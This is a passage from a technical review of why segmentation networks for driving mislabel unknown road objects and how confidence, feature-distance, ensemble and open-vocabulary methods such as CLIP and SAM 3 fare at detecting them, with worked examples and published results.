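| Highest Gaussian score | 58.9% | 49.9% |

The Gaussian score also depends on distance to the class average, but it divides the distance in each dimension by how much the class normally varies there. A deviation of 2 therefore counts for less in a class that varies widely than in one that varies little.

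Choosing the highest activation corresponds to what argmax does in a conventional model, and it matched the table least often of the three rules. Its accuracy differs from that of the nearest-average rule by 14.4 percentage points on motorcycle pixels and 14.5 on train pixels, so the two rules must have chosen different classes on at least that share of the pixels in each case.

The comparison is biased towards distance, though, because every network in the rows above was trained with a loss that pulls each pixel's logits towards the average of its class. Sodano and colleagues also measured distance between logits, not between the longer feature vectors that precede them. In a network without this and the other extra losses, distance might do no better than the highest activation.

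The table of correct answers is also debatable. Sodano and colleagues chose the pairs by how road users behave, so a truck goes with a bus. Bicycle is a known class in this version of the dataset, and many people would say a motorcycle looks more like a bicycle than a car, but a model that labelled every motorcycle pixel "bicycle" would score zero. The 39.9% therefore measures agreement with one practical convention, and part of the remaining 60% may be labels that other people would accept.

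Which objects count as unknown depends on judgement. The benchmark paper *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021) points out that the boundary between cars, vans and rickshaws is fuzzy, so labelling a rickshaw "car" may or may not be an error.

### Why small objects tend to become road

A pixel's feature vector also depends on the pixel's surroundings, so a small object contributes only part of the information in the vectors of its own pixels. Suppose the deepest features lie on a grid at one-sixteenth of the image's resolution, so that each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels. An object of 20 by 20 pixels is 1.25 cells wide and 1.25 cells high. It can fill at most one cell completely, and any other cell it overlaps also contains some road.

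Road is then a reasonable guess for a model that has to name a known class, because shadows, manhole covers and painted markings are also small patches that look different from the surrounding asphalt, and they belong to the road. The object's position also makes road a likely guess, since road occupies much the same part of most images, as the Cityscapes baseline that ignored the image showed.

*Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* (2020) shows a street scene in which PSP-Net, a widely used segmentation network, labels several clearly visible obstacles as road. The paper's method treats the areas labeled road or sidewalk as drivable and adds a separate step that searches them for obstacles.

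Low resolution is only part of the explanation, because many networks combine the coarse features with finer ones from earlier layers to recover sharp outlines. A distant sofa may therefore be detectable in the features, but the network may still label it road because training never required it to tell sofas from road.

### Larger objects

A sofa close to the car might measure 320 by 160 pixels, which is 20 by 10 cells on the same grid. Of these cells, 144 are surrounded only by other sofa cells, so the sofa's own appearance has more influence on their labels. Among the 19 Cityscapes classes, truck, building and wall have large flat surfaces and straight edges, so they are plausible labels for a boxy object. The model could label the backrest as truck and the shaded base as road.

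An unknown object seems more likely to receive a patchwork of labels from networks that classify each pixel separately. *Diffusion for Out-of-Distribution Detection on Road Scenes and Beyond* (2024) notes that pixels in the same Mask2Former mask tend to have very similar scores. A single label may therefore cover the whole object.

That paper also introduces a test set of 111 indoor and outdoor images with objects outside the class list of ADE20K. For some of these images, it lists the three most prominent classes that two models, SETR and Mask2Former, gave to the unknown region. Several times the models gave the object a frequent class from its immediate surroundings, such as wall, person or building, although the object did not resemble it. They also labeled some objects as things that look similar, such as a parachute as a tent and Segways as minibikes. In a few cases the label was something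 one might expect in such a place, such as a towel in a restroom.

The two models often agreed on the frequent neighbouring classes but differed on the look-alikes. Two networks with the same class list may therefore label the same unknown object, such as a sofa, differently. These examples may not be typical, because the authors inspected the outputs of segmentation models when selecting the test images.

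Published counts of the labels that models give to unknown objects are hard to find. A useful count would show how often each type and size of unknown object received each known class. The closest figures are the highest-activation results from Sodano and colleagues, which count only one known class for each unknown class. The common claim that models label small unknown objects as road and large boxy ones as truck or building therefore rests on examples and on reasoning about how networks use context.

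### The familiarity hypothesis

The familiarity hypothesis helps explain why an unknown object can score well on a known class. It holds that networks detect unknown objects mainly through the absence of familiar features, and that new features contribute little. *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) credits the hypothesis to Dietterich and Guyer (2022).

Suppose a network has learned to respond to wheels, windscreens, large flat sides and straight upper edges, each of which raises the logit for truck. A sofa has no wheels or windscreen, which lowers the logit, but it may have the flat side and the straight edge. If no other class scores higher, the network labels the sofa as truck. The cushions do not lower the truck logit if the network never learned a feature for them. On this account, an unknown object receives the class whose heavily weighted features it shares most.

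*All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* reports two supporting experiments. In the first, a network trained on MNIST digits was tested on handwritten characters from other alphabets (the Omniglot dataset) and on images made of noise. In the second, a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, was tested on unknown photographs that were either shrunk or cropped to the right size. The unknown images that shared more with the training images were harder to detect. These were the characters and the shrunken photographs, which keep the object's overall shape.

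These results are consistent with the hypothesis but do not test its main claim. Noise lacks the pen strokes of a digit and also contains textures that no digit has, so a detector that responded to new features would also detect noise easily.

*Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) argues that detection based only on familiar features will consistently miss anomalies made up of truly new features, which the network's features capture poorly. The paper proposes treating whatever the familiar features leave unexplained as evidence of novelty, and reports fewer missed anomalies as a result. A truck with a sofa strapped to its side would be an example of an anomaly missed by relying on familiar features, because all the familiar features of a truck are still there.

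*From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for a related finding, that networks confidently mistake new categories for very similar known ones. On a road, this would affect caravans more than sofas, because caravans share many more features with the known vehicle classes.

### The attenuation hypothesis

In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) attribute networks' reliance on familiar features to the output weights. Each class needs only some of the features, so training gives many of the others a weight close to zero for that class. The network may respond strongly to something new in the image, but multiplying that response by a small weight removes most of it before it reaches the logit. They call this the attenuation hypothesis.

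The sofa pixel at (1, 5) was an extreme case of this, with a weight of exactly zero. Small nonzero weights can cause a different problem when a feature's response is very large. Suppose a feature that responds to fabric has a weight of 0.01 for truck. A response of 5 adds only 0.05 to truck's logit, but a response of 500 adds 5, which may be enough to decide the label. Rabinowitz and colleagues suggest that unknown objects can produce unusually large responses that have this effect despite the small weights.

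Their illustration compares images of one ImageNet class with the unknown images that a large image classifier assigned to that class most confidently. The average logit was 8.96 for the known images and 8.14 for the unknown ones, so the output barely separated them, although the feature vectors before the multiplication looked clearly different. A score that compares both the features and the weighted features with their class averages was 0.65 for the known images and 0.37 for the unknown ones. The example shows that attenuation can hide a large difference, but it doesn't show how often this happens, because they picked the most confident errors for a single class.

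The two hypotheses differ on whether the network has a feature for cushions. If it never formed one, changing the output weights will not help. Under the attenuation hypothesis, the network has the feature but the output weights suppress it, so the information is still present one layer earlier. The example favours attenuation because the logits were nearly equal while the feature vectors differed. However, that classifier had learned 1,000 classes, and a segmentation model trained on 19 may have fewer features that respond to furniture.

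Both hypotheses come from work on whole images. Segmentation complicates them because the feature vector of a pixel on a small sofa also contains information about the road around it. The pixel therefore has familiar road features, which have high weights for the road class.

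## Why confidence and feature distance often give no warning

The usual baseline for detecting unknown objects is the maximum softmax score, which is a pixel's highest class probability, because it needs no extra training. A developer could leave a pixel blank whenever this score is below 70%, say, so a sofa pixel whose top class is truck at 30% would be left blank. But this helps only if unknown objects get lower scores than known ones, and standard training does nothing to ensure that. Another option is to flag pixels whose feature vectors lie far from those of the training images, but this fails when the network gives an unknown object much the same features as a known one.

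### Confidence far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, for many networks, confidence eventually rises towards 100% as inputs become less like the training data. The proof covers networks made of linear operations such as convolutions, plus pooling and the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

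For a given input, some ReLUs output zero and the others pass their input on unchanged. With this pattern fixed, the network acts as one affine function, meaning a matrix times the input plus a constant vector. Other inputs can produce other patterns, but the number of patterns is finite, so the input space splits into finitely many flat-sided regions, and the network is affine within each.

Now take an input $x$ and multiply all its values by a growing factor $\alpha$. The inputs $\alpha x$ move along a straight line. Because the regions are convex, the line cannot return to a region it has left, so it eventually enters one and stays there. In that region, the logits of classes $k$ and $j$ differ by

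$$z_k(\alpha x) - z_j(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k - v_j)\cdot x + (a_k - a_j)$$

where $v_k$ is the matrix row for class $k$ and $a_k$ its constant. The first term grows in proportion to $\alpha$, while the second stays the same.

Suppose two classes have equal constants and their logits differ by 0.1 at $x$. The leading class has a probability of 0.525, so the two are almost tied. At $100x$ the gap is 10 and the probability is 0.99995. With 18 other classes, each with a logit 10 below the leader's, the probability would still be 0.999. Moving the input far from the training data has only raised the network's confidence in the same class.

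The theorem holds for almost every direction, provided that no region's matrix has two identical rows. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine a normally trained network breaking this condition. Dividing all logits by a constant "temperature", a common way to soften overconfident probabilities, does not help, because the gaps between the divided logits still grow without limit. A radial basis function network avoids the problem because each of its logits is a sum of terms that shrink with distance from the training points. Far from all of these points, every logit is close to zero, and each of the $K$ classes gets a probability of about $1/K$.

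The theorem has less bearing on photographs of sofas than the paper's title suggests. Pixel values have a maximum, as Hein and colleagues note, so a photograph multiplied by 100 is no longer a photograph. The proof also doesn't cover current transformers, because they aren't piecewise affine. Their attention layers multiply computed values by each other, and their normalisation layers divide by a computed scale.

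The last layer of a transformer is usually still linear, so longer feature vectors would produce larger gaps there too. But real unknown images typically have shorter feature vectors than known images, according to earlier findings cited in *Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021). So the theorem rules out a guarantee that strange inputs get low confidence, but it doesn't explain why a particular sofa gets high confidence.

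### Doubt about the label and doubt about being known

A better explanation for ordinary photographs is that softmax confidence measures uncertainty about which known label is correct. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from uncertainty about whether the input belongs to any known class. Confidence may be low for a distant vehicle that could be a truck or a bus, even though both are known classes. It may be high for an unknown object such as a sofa if the sofa shares several features with trucks and none with the other classes.

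Li and colleagues tested the case of the distant vehicle with ImageNet photographs that show several known objects, such as a desk with a computer and a cup. More than one label is correct for each of these images, so the models' uncertainty was much higher for them than for other known images. The unknown images came from ImageNet-OOD, a set of classes that do not overlap with ImageNet's usual 1,000. Scores based on the logits separated the unknown images from the photographs of several known objects with an AUROC of only about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance.

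Researchers trained a small network to tell cars from trucks and then showed it dogs. It labelled many of the dogs "truck", with confidences that overlapped completely with those for real trucks, so no confidence threshold could separate the two. A network with only two classes is an extreme case, but they found something similar in a ResNet-50 trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. It was often highly confident about images from the "striped" category of Textures, a dataset of surface patterns, and the scores they tried for detecting unknown images did no better than chance on that category.

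Those are selected failures. For a broader picture, they compared 14 networks on three sets of unknown images and measured the share of unknown images that pass as known when the threshold accepts 95% of the known ones. (This reverses FPR95 as defined earlier, which counts known pixels wrongly flagged.) The average was 66.5% for maximum softmax and above 60% for each of the maximum logit, the entropy and the energy score, which combines all the logits into one number.

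| Network and unknown images | Accepted with maximum softmax | Accepted with maximum logit |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-OOD | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| ResNet-50, Textures | 66.2% | 54.4% |
| DINOv2 (ViT-G/14), ImageNet-OOD | 56.2% | 44.8% |
| DINOv2 (ViT-G/14), Textures | 48.0% | 34.4% |

The table shows two of the 14 networks. DINOv2, which learned from a very large collection of unlabelled images, does much better than ResNet-50, but even at its best here it fails to flag a third of the unknown images. The maximum logit usually helps, though not for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-OOD.

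Li and colleagues report the same problem in a language model used to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A threshold that accepted 95% of familiar examples also accepted about 95% of examples from SNLI, a dataset based on image captions. This is weaker evidence about unknown objects, because SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so the model may still label the accepted examples correctly.

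### Class boundaries

Every image contains many pixels of known classes whose label is doubtful, because every boundary between two classes produces some. At a kerb, for example, a pixel's feature vector mixes information from the road and the sidewalk, and annotators draw the line in different places. A probability near 50% for each class is therefore about right, but a rule based on low confidence still flags the pixel as unknown.

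If the feature vector at the kerb is halfway between a typical road vector and a typical sidewalk vector, its logits are also halfway between theirs. The sofa's logits, as in the earlier example, show weak evidence for every class but a clear lead for truck.

| Pixel | Logits for road, sidewalk, truck | Maximum softmax | Maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the road | (8, 0, 0) | 0.999 | 8 |
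| Kerb | (4, 4, 0) | 0.495 | 4 |
| Sofa | (−4, −5, 2) | 0.997 | 2 |

Maximum softmax ranks the kerb far above the sofa as a suspected unknown object. Maximum logit ranks the sofa first, but it still ranks the kerb above the road. If the sofa's truck logit were 5 rather than 2, maximum logit would rank the kerb above the sofa too.

A thin line of false alarms can sharply lower average precision (AP). For example, an image of two million pixels might contain a sofa covering 5,000 pixels and blurred class boundaries covering 40,000. If every boundary pixel ranks above every sofa pixel, and every sofa pixel above everything else, AUROC is 98% and FPR95 is 2%, which both look excellent. But AP is only about 6%, because almost nine in ten flagged pixels are boundary pixels even when the whole sofa has been flagged.

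Shoeb and colleagues point out that entropy is a reliable anomaly score only when the known inputs contain no ambiguous cases. Class boundaries probably matter less in their comparison, however, because both test sets score only the road area, which leaves out most boundaries between other classes.

### When the features are already the same

Features contain more information than logits, which is a reason to try finding the sofa by distances between feature vectors. To test how much information features hold for telling known images from unknown ones, Li and colleagues computed feature vectors for both groups using four networks trained on ImageNet. They then trained a linear classifier on vectors from both groups and tested it on vectors left out of training. They call this classifier an oracle because a real detector has no labelled examples of the unknown objects it will meet.

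On the harder datasets, even the oracle could not separate the groups cleanly. With the largest DINOv2 model, its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than five percentage points below perfect. Li and colleagues regard this shortfall as error that no feature-based method can remove. The test shows a limit only for methods that draw a flat boundary, and a curved one might separate the groups better. But an oracle trained on the unknown classes has a large advantage over any practical method, so the shortfall is still informative.

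A simple example is a ResNet-18 trained on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, which classified 95% of test images correctly. Dogs served as the unknown class. Their feature vectors overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats, and a distance-based score separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 0.537. Features such as fur or legs are enough to distinguish cats from airplanes and trucks, but dogs share those features, and training did not reward features that distinguish cats from dogs.

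Here the network never formed a useful feature, as the familiarity hypothesis predicts, rather than forming one that the output weights suppress. A driving model has to distinguish 19 classes, not three, so it needs more features, but none of those classes requires it to tell upholstery from painted metal.

### Irrelevant directions

Even when a network has a suitable feature, distance may not reveal the sofa, because it adds up differences in all directions. Li and colleagues tested the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a feature vector lies from the nearest class average, relative to the usual variation in each direction.

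Suppose the feature vectors of known pixels have 256 independent, normally distributed dimensions, each scaled to an average squared deviation of 1. The squared distance of a known pixel then averages 256, with a standard deviation of about 23. A sofa pixel that deviates by 3 in two dimensions and varies like a known pixel in the other 254 has an average squared distance of 272. The extra 16 is less than one standard deviation, so it is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. If a detector used only the two relevant dimensions, known pixels would average 2 with a standard deviation of 2, and the sofa pixel's 18 would stand out.

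Li and colleagues used both known and unknown images to find a smaller set of directions, which raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best for one set of unknown images made detection worse on others, so a developer who doesn't know which objects will appear on the road can't choose the best directions in advance. Two refined versions of the Mahalanobis distance estimate the relevant directions from known images alone, but they gave little or no improvement on transformers.

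Adding distance-based scores to logit-based scores improved detection on Textures for some networks but gave no clear advantage on ImageNet-OOD. Neither kind of score can distinguish known from unknown images that have the same features.

Estimating directly how common an input is in the training data has a related problem. Li and colleagues imagine a training set with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If a model learns the frequency of each breed, a typical dog looks 100 times rarer than a typical cat, although both are known. In practice, an image-generating model trained on ImageNet failed badly at detecting images from the Textures dataset but did reasonably well on photographs from iNaturalist, a collection of plants and animals.

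Li and colleagues also tried remedies that change the training. In one, they added a third class, "other", to a network that classified keyboards and porcupines, and used cups and skyscrapers as examples of the new class. The network then recognised bottles and cans, which resemble cups, as "other", but had trouble with hamsters and mice. Outlier exposure, which trains the network to be uncertain about stand-ins for unknown objects, improved detection on most sets of unknown images but not on handwritten digits. It also lowered accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of known classes, such as noisy or blurred ones.

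Their conclusion that the whole approach is flawed seems stronger than these results justify. The experiments show that better scoring rules cannot remove some errors, but that richer pre-training reduces those errors.

### Dropout and ensembles

Another possibility is to ask several networks and see whether they disagree. An ensemble consists of networks trained separately on the same task. Dropout sampling is a cheaper substitute that runs one network several times, each time with a random selection of its units switched off. In principle, disagreement reveals gaps in what the training data have taught the model. Shoeb and colleagues write this as

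$$\underbrace{H[\text{average prediction}]}_{\text{total uncertainty}} = \underbrace{I[\text{label; weights}]}_{\text{disagreement}} + \underbrace{\text{average } H[\text{prediction}]}_{\text{ambiguity}}$$

where $H$ is entropy and $I$ is mutual information, which is zero when all networks make the same prediction. The table applies the formula to two networks and two classes.

| Pixel | Truck probability in each network | Total | Disagreement | Ambiguity |
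|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous known object | 0.50, 0.50 | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Unknown object, networks disagree | 1.00, 0.00 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Unknown object, networks agree | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.08 bits | 0 | 0.08 bits |

Total uncertainty does not distinguish the first row from the second. Disagreement does, but it gives no warning in the third row, where both networks label the sofa "truck". They could plausibly make the same mistake because both learned from the same 19 classes and can rely on the same flat sides and straight edges.

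More training data can make unknown inputs harder to detect. Li and colleagues trained a final layer to classify airplanes, dogs and trucks and estimated how uncertain its weights were. With more images, the range of plausible weights narrowed, and performance at detecting unknown inputs fell toward that of a single network. The extra images settled how to classify those three classes but provided no information about other objects.

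### Results on road obstacles

Scores that work on whole images do not necessarily work on pixels. *Efficacy of Pixel-Level OOD Detection for Semantic Segmentation* (Angus, Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) adapted several image-level methods to two segmentation networks. Every method did significantly worse on pixels, and their ranking also changed.

The comparison by Shoeb and colleagues shows how three simple scores perform on road obstacles.

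| Score | Obstacle track: AP | Obstacle track: FPR95 | LostAndFound-NoKnown: AP | LostAndFound-NoKnown: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 15.72% | 16.60% | 30.14% | 33.20% |
| Dropout sampling | 4.88% | 50.31% | 36.78% | 35.55% |
| Ensemble | 1.06% | 77.20% | 2.89% | 82.03% |

A score assigned at random would have an FPR95 of 95%, so the ensemble does little better than guessing on either dataset. Dropout sampling beats maximum softmax in AP on LostAndFound-NoKnown, which resembles Cityscapes, but does much worse on the obstacle track. Perhaps night and snow make the dropout samples differ on ordinary road as well. The table can't show whether this is true. It also doesn't show that ensembles must fail, because the three rows may come from different networks and training set-ups.

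Shoeb and colleagues attribute the poor results to closed-set models' overconfidence about unseen classes. They also conclude from their own experiments that the maximum logit clearly outperforms maximum softmax. In the DINOv2 experiment described earlier, the maximum logit reached an AP of 42.7% on the obstacle track, against 15.72% for maximum softmax in the table.

But this comparison changes the encoder (the part that computes the features) as well as the score, and the experiment has no maximum softmax result on DINOv2. Since softmax entropy tied with the maximum logit on that track, much of the improvement probably came from the encoder. The evidence for logits is stronger on LostAndFound-NoKnown, where entropy performed much worse.

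### Whether better classifiers reject unknown objects better

If a better encoder helps this much, detecting unknown objects may largely be a matter of building better classifiers. Vaze and colleagues argued this for whole images. They trained networks on some classes of standard datasets, held out the other classes as unknown, and found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy on the known classes and the AUROC for separating known from unknown.

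The comparison seems to pool datasets of very different difficulty, so this correlation may partly reflect that easy datasets give high values of both. However, improved training was also tested on individual datasets. With more epochs, stronger image augmentation and other standard techniques, the AUROC of maximum softmax on TinyImageNet, where 180 of the 200 classes were unknown, rose from a previously reported 57.7% to 82.7%. Switching to the maximum logit added only 0.3 points there, but 3.5 on CIFAR-10.

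Across many networks trained on ImageNet, those that classified known classes more accurately also tended to detect unknown classes better. The correlation was 0.88 for unknown classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for less similar classes. Within the ResNet family it was almost perfect. Detection can still be poor despite a strong correlation. A ResNet-50 with 78.8% accuracy reached an AUROC of 78.7% on the easier unknown classes and 72.8% on the harder ones.

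Vaze and colleagues explain the trend through calibration. When a classifier is calibrated, its predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. With unlimited data, cross-entropy training would produce a calibrated classifier, so more accurate models should give low confidence where they are likely to be wrong. This argument concerns inputs that belong to a known class. Probabilities can be perfectly calibrated for known classes and contain no information about unknown ones, as in the example of the sofa with a 90% chance of being unknown.

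#### Later tests

In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested whether more accurate classifiers are better at detecting unknown images. They applied 21 anomaly scores to eight sets of unknown images, using 56 ResNet-50 models with the same network design, trained on ImageNet by different methods. Among models with accuracy up to 76.2%, that of the original ResNet-50, detection improved with accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.38). Among more accurate models, it declined slightly as accuracy rose (−0.08). Across all models, the correlation was 0.04.

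Neither half of this pattern is very strong evidence by itself. The models below 76.2% were mostly trained to resist deliberately manipulated inputs, which lowers their accuracy and brings their logits closer together. The decline above 76.2% is small overall and depends on the score. It is pronounced for some methods tuned to the activations of normally trained networks and absent for at least one other. The study does show that higher accuracy does not guarantee better detection of unknown objects. Krumpl and colleagues suggest that heavy regularisation, such as training on blends of two images, raises accuracy but also narrows the range of the maximum logit, so known and unknown images overlap more.

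These findings need not contradict those of Vaze and colleagues. The ResNet family presumably includes networks of different depths, and a larger network may learn more features that help with both tasks, while a training method that makes the same network more accurate may not. Li and colleagues saw a similar change among 54 pre-trained models of many designs. Accuracy and detection rose together at first, but detection on ImageNet-OOD varied much more once accuracy reached about 75%. Some of the best models had also seen the supposedly unknown classes during pre-training.

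Krumpl and colleagues also measured how well three scores separate unknown images from known images that the network classified correctly or incorrectly.

| Score | AUROC, correctly classified known images | AUROC, misclassified known images |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 90.72% | 67.70% |
| KNN (distance to similar training images) | 89.13% | 83.96% |
| GRAM (activation statistics from many layers) | 89.67% | 89.66% |

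Maximum softmax often does not distinguish a misclassified known image from an unknown object, so accuracy directly affects its AUROC. If both values in the first row stayed the same while accuracy rose from 60% to 80%, the overall AUROC would rise from 81.5% to 86.1% because fewer known images would be misclassified, even though the network would be no better at recognising that a sofa is new. Misclassification cannot be the whole explanation, though, since Krumpl and colleagues found the same rise and fall when they counted only correctly classified images.

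The best score therefore depends on the trained network. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) found that the ranking of scores is related to how close a network is to neural collapse, even after accounting for accuracy. It used measurements of collapse to predict good scores for a new network without any unknown images. Compared with always using the best single score, this cut the average loss from a poor choice by 55 to 80%. Developers therefore have some basis for choosing a score, although no choice helps if the network gives unknown and known objects the same features. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) found that scores sensitive to the length of the feature vector did consistently well in large tests, which fits the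 advantage of the maximum logit over maximum softmax.

All these tests of the claim by Vaze and colleagues use whole images, and there seems to be no comparably controlled test on segmentation networks. The closest evidence comes from *Generalize or Detect?* (2024), which compared how well segmentation methods label known classes and detect unknown objects. Methods built to find unknown objects typically scored below the baseline on known classes, and methods built to handle new conditions such as unfamiliar weather scored below it on unknown objects. Li (2026), in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, reports a similar difficulty for image classifiers that keep adjusting to new data during use.

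The conflict may not be unavoidable, because the method proposed in *Generalize or Detect?* improved on earlier ones in both respects.

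## Whether open vocabularies remove the forced choice

An open-vocabulary segmentation model receives its class names as text when it runs, so a developer can add "sofa" to the 19 Cityscapes names without retraining. The model still gives each pixel the best match on the list. Adding "sofa" lets the model label a sofa correctly, but a mattress or a torn-off bumper still gets one of the 20 names.

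### How a word becomes a class

Many of these models build on CLIP, a pair of networks trained on 400 million images and the texts that accompanied them online. One network turns an image into a feature vector, and the other turns a text into a vector of the same length. Training moved the vectors of matching images and texts closer together and pushed mismatched ones apart. For segmentation, developers adapt the image network to produce a vector for every pixel or region.

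To label a pixel with feature vector $f$, the model turns each name $k$ on the list into a text vector $t_k$ and computes the cosine similarity

$$s_k = \frac{f \cdot t_k}{\|f\|\,\|t_k\|}$$

which is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The argmax then picks the name with the highest similarity. In effect, the text vectors replace the learned weight vectors of a conventional output layer, although some models process the similarities further before choosing.

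CLIP has probably seen many sofas, so the closed-set assumption is no longer about the training data. *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2024) applies it instead to the "query set", the list of names that the developer supplies. If a sofa pixel has a similarity of 0.24 to "truck", 0.22 to "wall" and less to the other 17 names, a model that chooses the most similar name labels it "truck".

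| Name added to the 19 | Its similarity | Label of the sofa pixel |
|---|---|---|
| None | | truck |
| "sofa" | 0.31 | sofa |
| "object" | 0.23 | truck |
| "other" | 0.16 | truck |

With slightly different numbers, "object" would score highest, but then it might also score highest on poles and traffic signs, which are objects too. The text network processes each name separately, so its vector for "other" is the same whatever else is on the list and cannot represent "none of the 19".

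Miller and colleagues tried a cruder catch-all on whole images. They added 2,500 random strings such as "braxl" to the 1,000 ImageNet names and treated an image as unknown if one of the strings scored highest. With the ImageBind model, the number of unknown images that received an ImageNet name fell from 50,000 to 22,872. But accuracy on known images also fell, from 76.8% to 68.4%, because the strings scored highest on some of those too. CLIP improved less: it still gave 35,092 unknown images an ImageNet name, and its accuracy on known images fell from 62.1% to 57.3%.

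Many open-vocabulary object detectors, which draw boxes instead of labelling pixels, already have a catch-all entry in their class list. This entry is often a vector of zeros, whose product with any image vector is zero, so it works as a fixed threshold. Six of the seven detectors that Miller and colleagues tested had one. When the threshold was set to keep 95% of the correct detections, at best about one in five accepted detections was correct, and the rest were errors on objects missing from the list.

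### Whether a long list is enough

One position is that a large vocabulary and broad training cover nearly everything that will appear in front of a camera. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025), which describes a segmentation model from Meta, reports 4 million distinct phrases in the model's main image dataset, almost certainly including names for sofas. The model's encoders had already been trained on 5.4 billion image-text pairs.

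The opposing position is that any finite list of names is still a closed set. Miller and colleagues tested this by showing six image classifiers each ImageNet photograph twice, once with all 1,000 names and once without the correct name, so that every answer in the second round was wrong. When the confidence threshold kept 95% of the correct answers from the first round, only 46% to 58% of all accepted answers were correct, using the better confidence scores for each model. These figures imply that 53% to 69% of the images with a missing name also passed the threshold. That is not much better than the closed-set networks tested by Li and colleagues, where maximum softmax accepted 66.5% of unknown images on average.

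The test is harsh in that it counts even a nearly correct label as an error. ImageNet contains many breeds of dog, so removing one leaves several that look almost the same. A driving system would do little harm by calling a sofa an armchair. A longer list of classes can therefore make wrong labels less harmful even when it doesn't contain the right one.

However, longer lists can make models perform worse. When Miller and colleagues added related names to the ImageNet list, the classifiers became worse both at naming known images and at rejecting unknown ones. SAM 3 reaches an mIoU of 60.8% on a dataset with 59 classes and 13.8% on one with 847. The datasets also differ in other ways, and many of the 847 classes are presumably rare, but a model given a long list clearly does not label everything on it reliably.

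Gasperini and colleagues argued in 2023 that no list includes crash debris. A developer could type in "debris", but crumpled metal, glass and torn upholstery don't look much alike. Carion and colleagues report that SAM 3 struggles with specialised terms outside its training, such as aircraft types. So a long list probably solves the sofa problem, since a sofa is a common object with a common name, but it offers much less assurance about things people rarely photograph or name.

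### Masks without class names

The original Segment Anything model (SAM) and its successor, SAM 2, avoid the forced choice because they don't classify objects. A user clicks on a point or draws a box, and the model returns the outline of whatever is there. A click on the sofa, for example, returns the sofa's outline without a label. *From Pixels to Concepts* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this class-agnostic mask prediction.

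But a click on the road returns an outline of the road in the same way. The mask doesn't show whether the object is on the Cityscapes list, so SAM and SAM 2 are useful for outlining an unknown object after another method has located it. Carion and colleagues say that recognising new concepts is inherently harder than outlining things in new kinds of images.

### Models that can report a concept as absent

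SAM 3 accepts a short phrase such as "yellow school bus" and returns a mask for every matching object, or no masks if nothing matches. It computes a presence score, which estimates whether the named thing appears anywhere in the image, and a match score for each candidate object. It multiplies each match score by the presence score and keeps the candidates with a product of at least 0.5.

Suppose a developer asks for "truck" in an image with a sofa and no truck. If the presence score is 0.05 and the sofa's match score is 0.7, the product is 0.035 and SAM 3 returns nothing. If a real truck is parked further down the road, the presence score might rise to 0.98. The product for the sofa is then 0.69, so the sofa comes back as a second truck. In this case the match score has to reject the sofa by itself. (It does get some practice, since Carion and colleagues train it on images that contain the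 named thing along with other objects.)

Prompting SAM 3 with each of the 19 Cityscapes classes in turn gives 19 separate masks, and a pixel can be left out of all of them. *CoCo-SAM3* (2026), a paper on open-vocabulary segmentation with SAM 3, describes the mask value at each pixel as the sigmoid of a single logit. A sofa pixel can therefore score low for every class, as it can with Mask2Former's masks. This removes the forced choice, unless the developer merges the masks by giving each pixel its highest-scoring class. However, a pixel outside every mask could be part of a sofa or a patch of road that SAM 3 missed.

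A model's ability to recognize that something is absent depends heavily on training with suitable examples. Carion and colleagues measured how well yes-or-no answers about presence matched the truth, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding up to 30 "hard negatives" per image, which are phrases for absent things that an earlier version of the model had wrongly found, raised the result from 0.44 to 0.68. In another comparison, the separate presence score added only 0.05.

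Liang and colleagues tested such refusals with 2,146 edited photographs, each paired with a misleading phrase. SAM 3 wrongly accepted 10.3% of the phrases when the edit changed an object's surface pattern, such as "giraffe" for a suitcase with giraffe markings. The rate was 7.9% for edits to the surroundings and 66.3% for edits to the material, such as "real airplane" for an airplane-shaped cloud. The material cases are contrived and matter little for roads, but the other two rates show that SAM 3 sometimes accepts a wrong name for an object because of its surface pattern or surroundings.

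#### Generic prompts

A prompt such as "unexpected object" probably can't replace the list. Wu, Liu and Zhen (2026) tested similar prompts in *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* and found that SAM 3 almost always reports no match. It reported a match for "salient object" on only 1% to 3% of the images in five datasets, although every image contained one. The wording matters even for things with ordinary names. In a dataset of transparent objects, SAM 3 reported a match for "glass" on 93% of the images and for "see-through object" on 1%. An updated version, SAM 3.1, gave almost identical results.

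The presence score causes much of this failure. On a dataset of camouflaged animals, the IoU of SAM 3's masks for "camouflaged object" rose from 0.010 to 0.469 when Wu and colleagues set the presence score to 1 and changed nothing else. The network had located many of the animals but discarded the results. With the score fixed at 1, SAM 3's output can no longer indicate that something is absent. Their solution is to train a new presence score on images that people have checked for the absence of the concept. They did not test unknown objects on roads, so whether this would work for "unexpected object" remains open.

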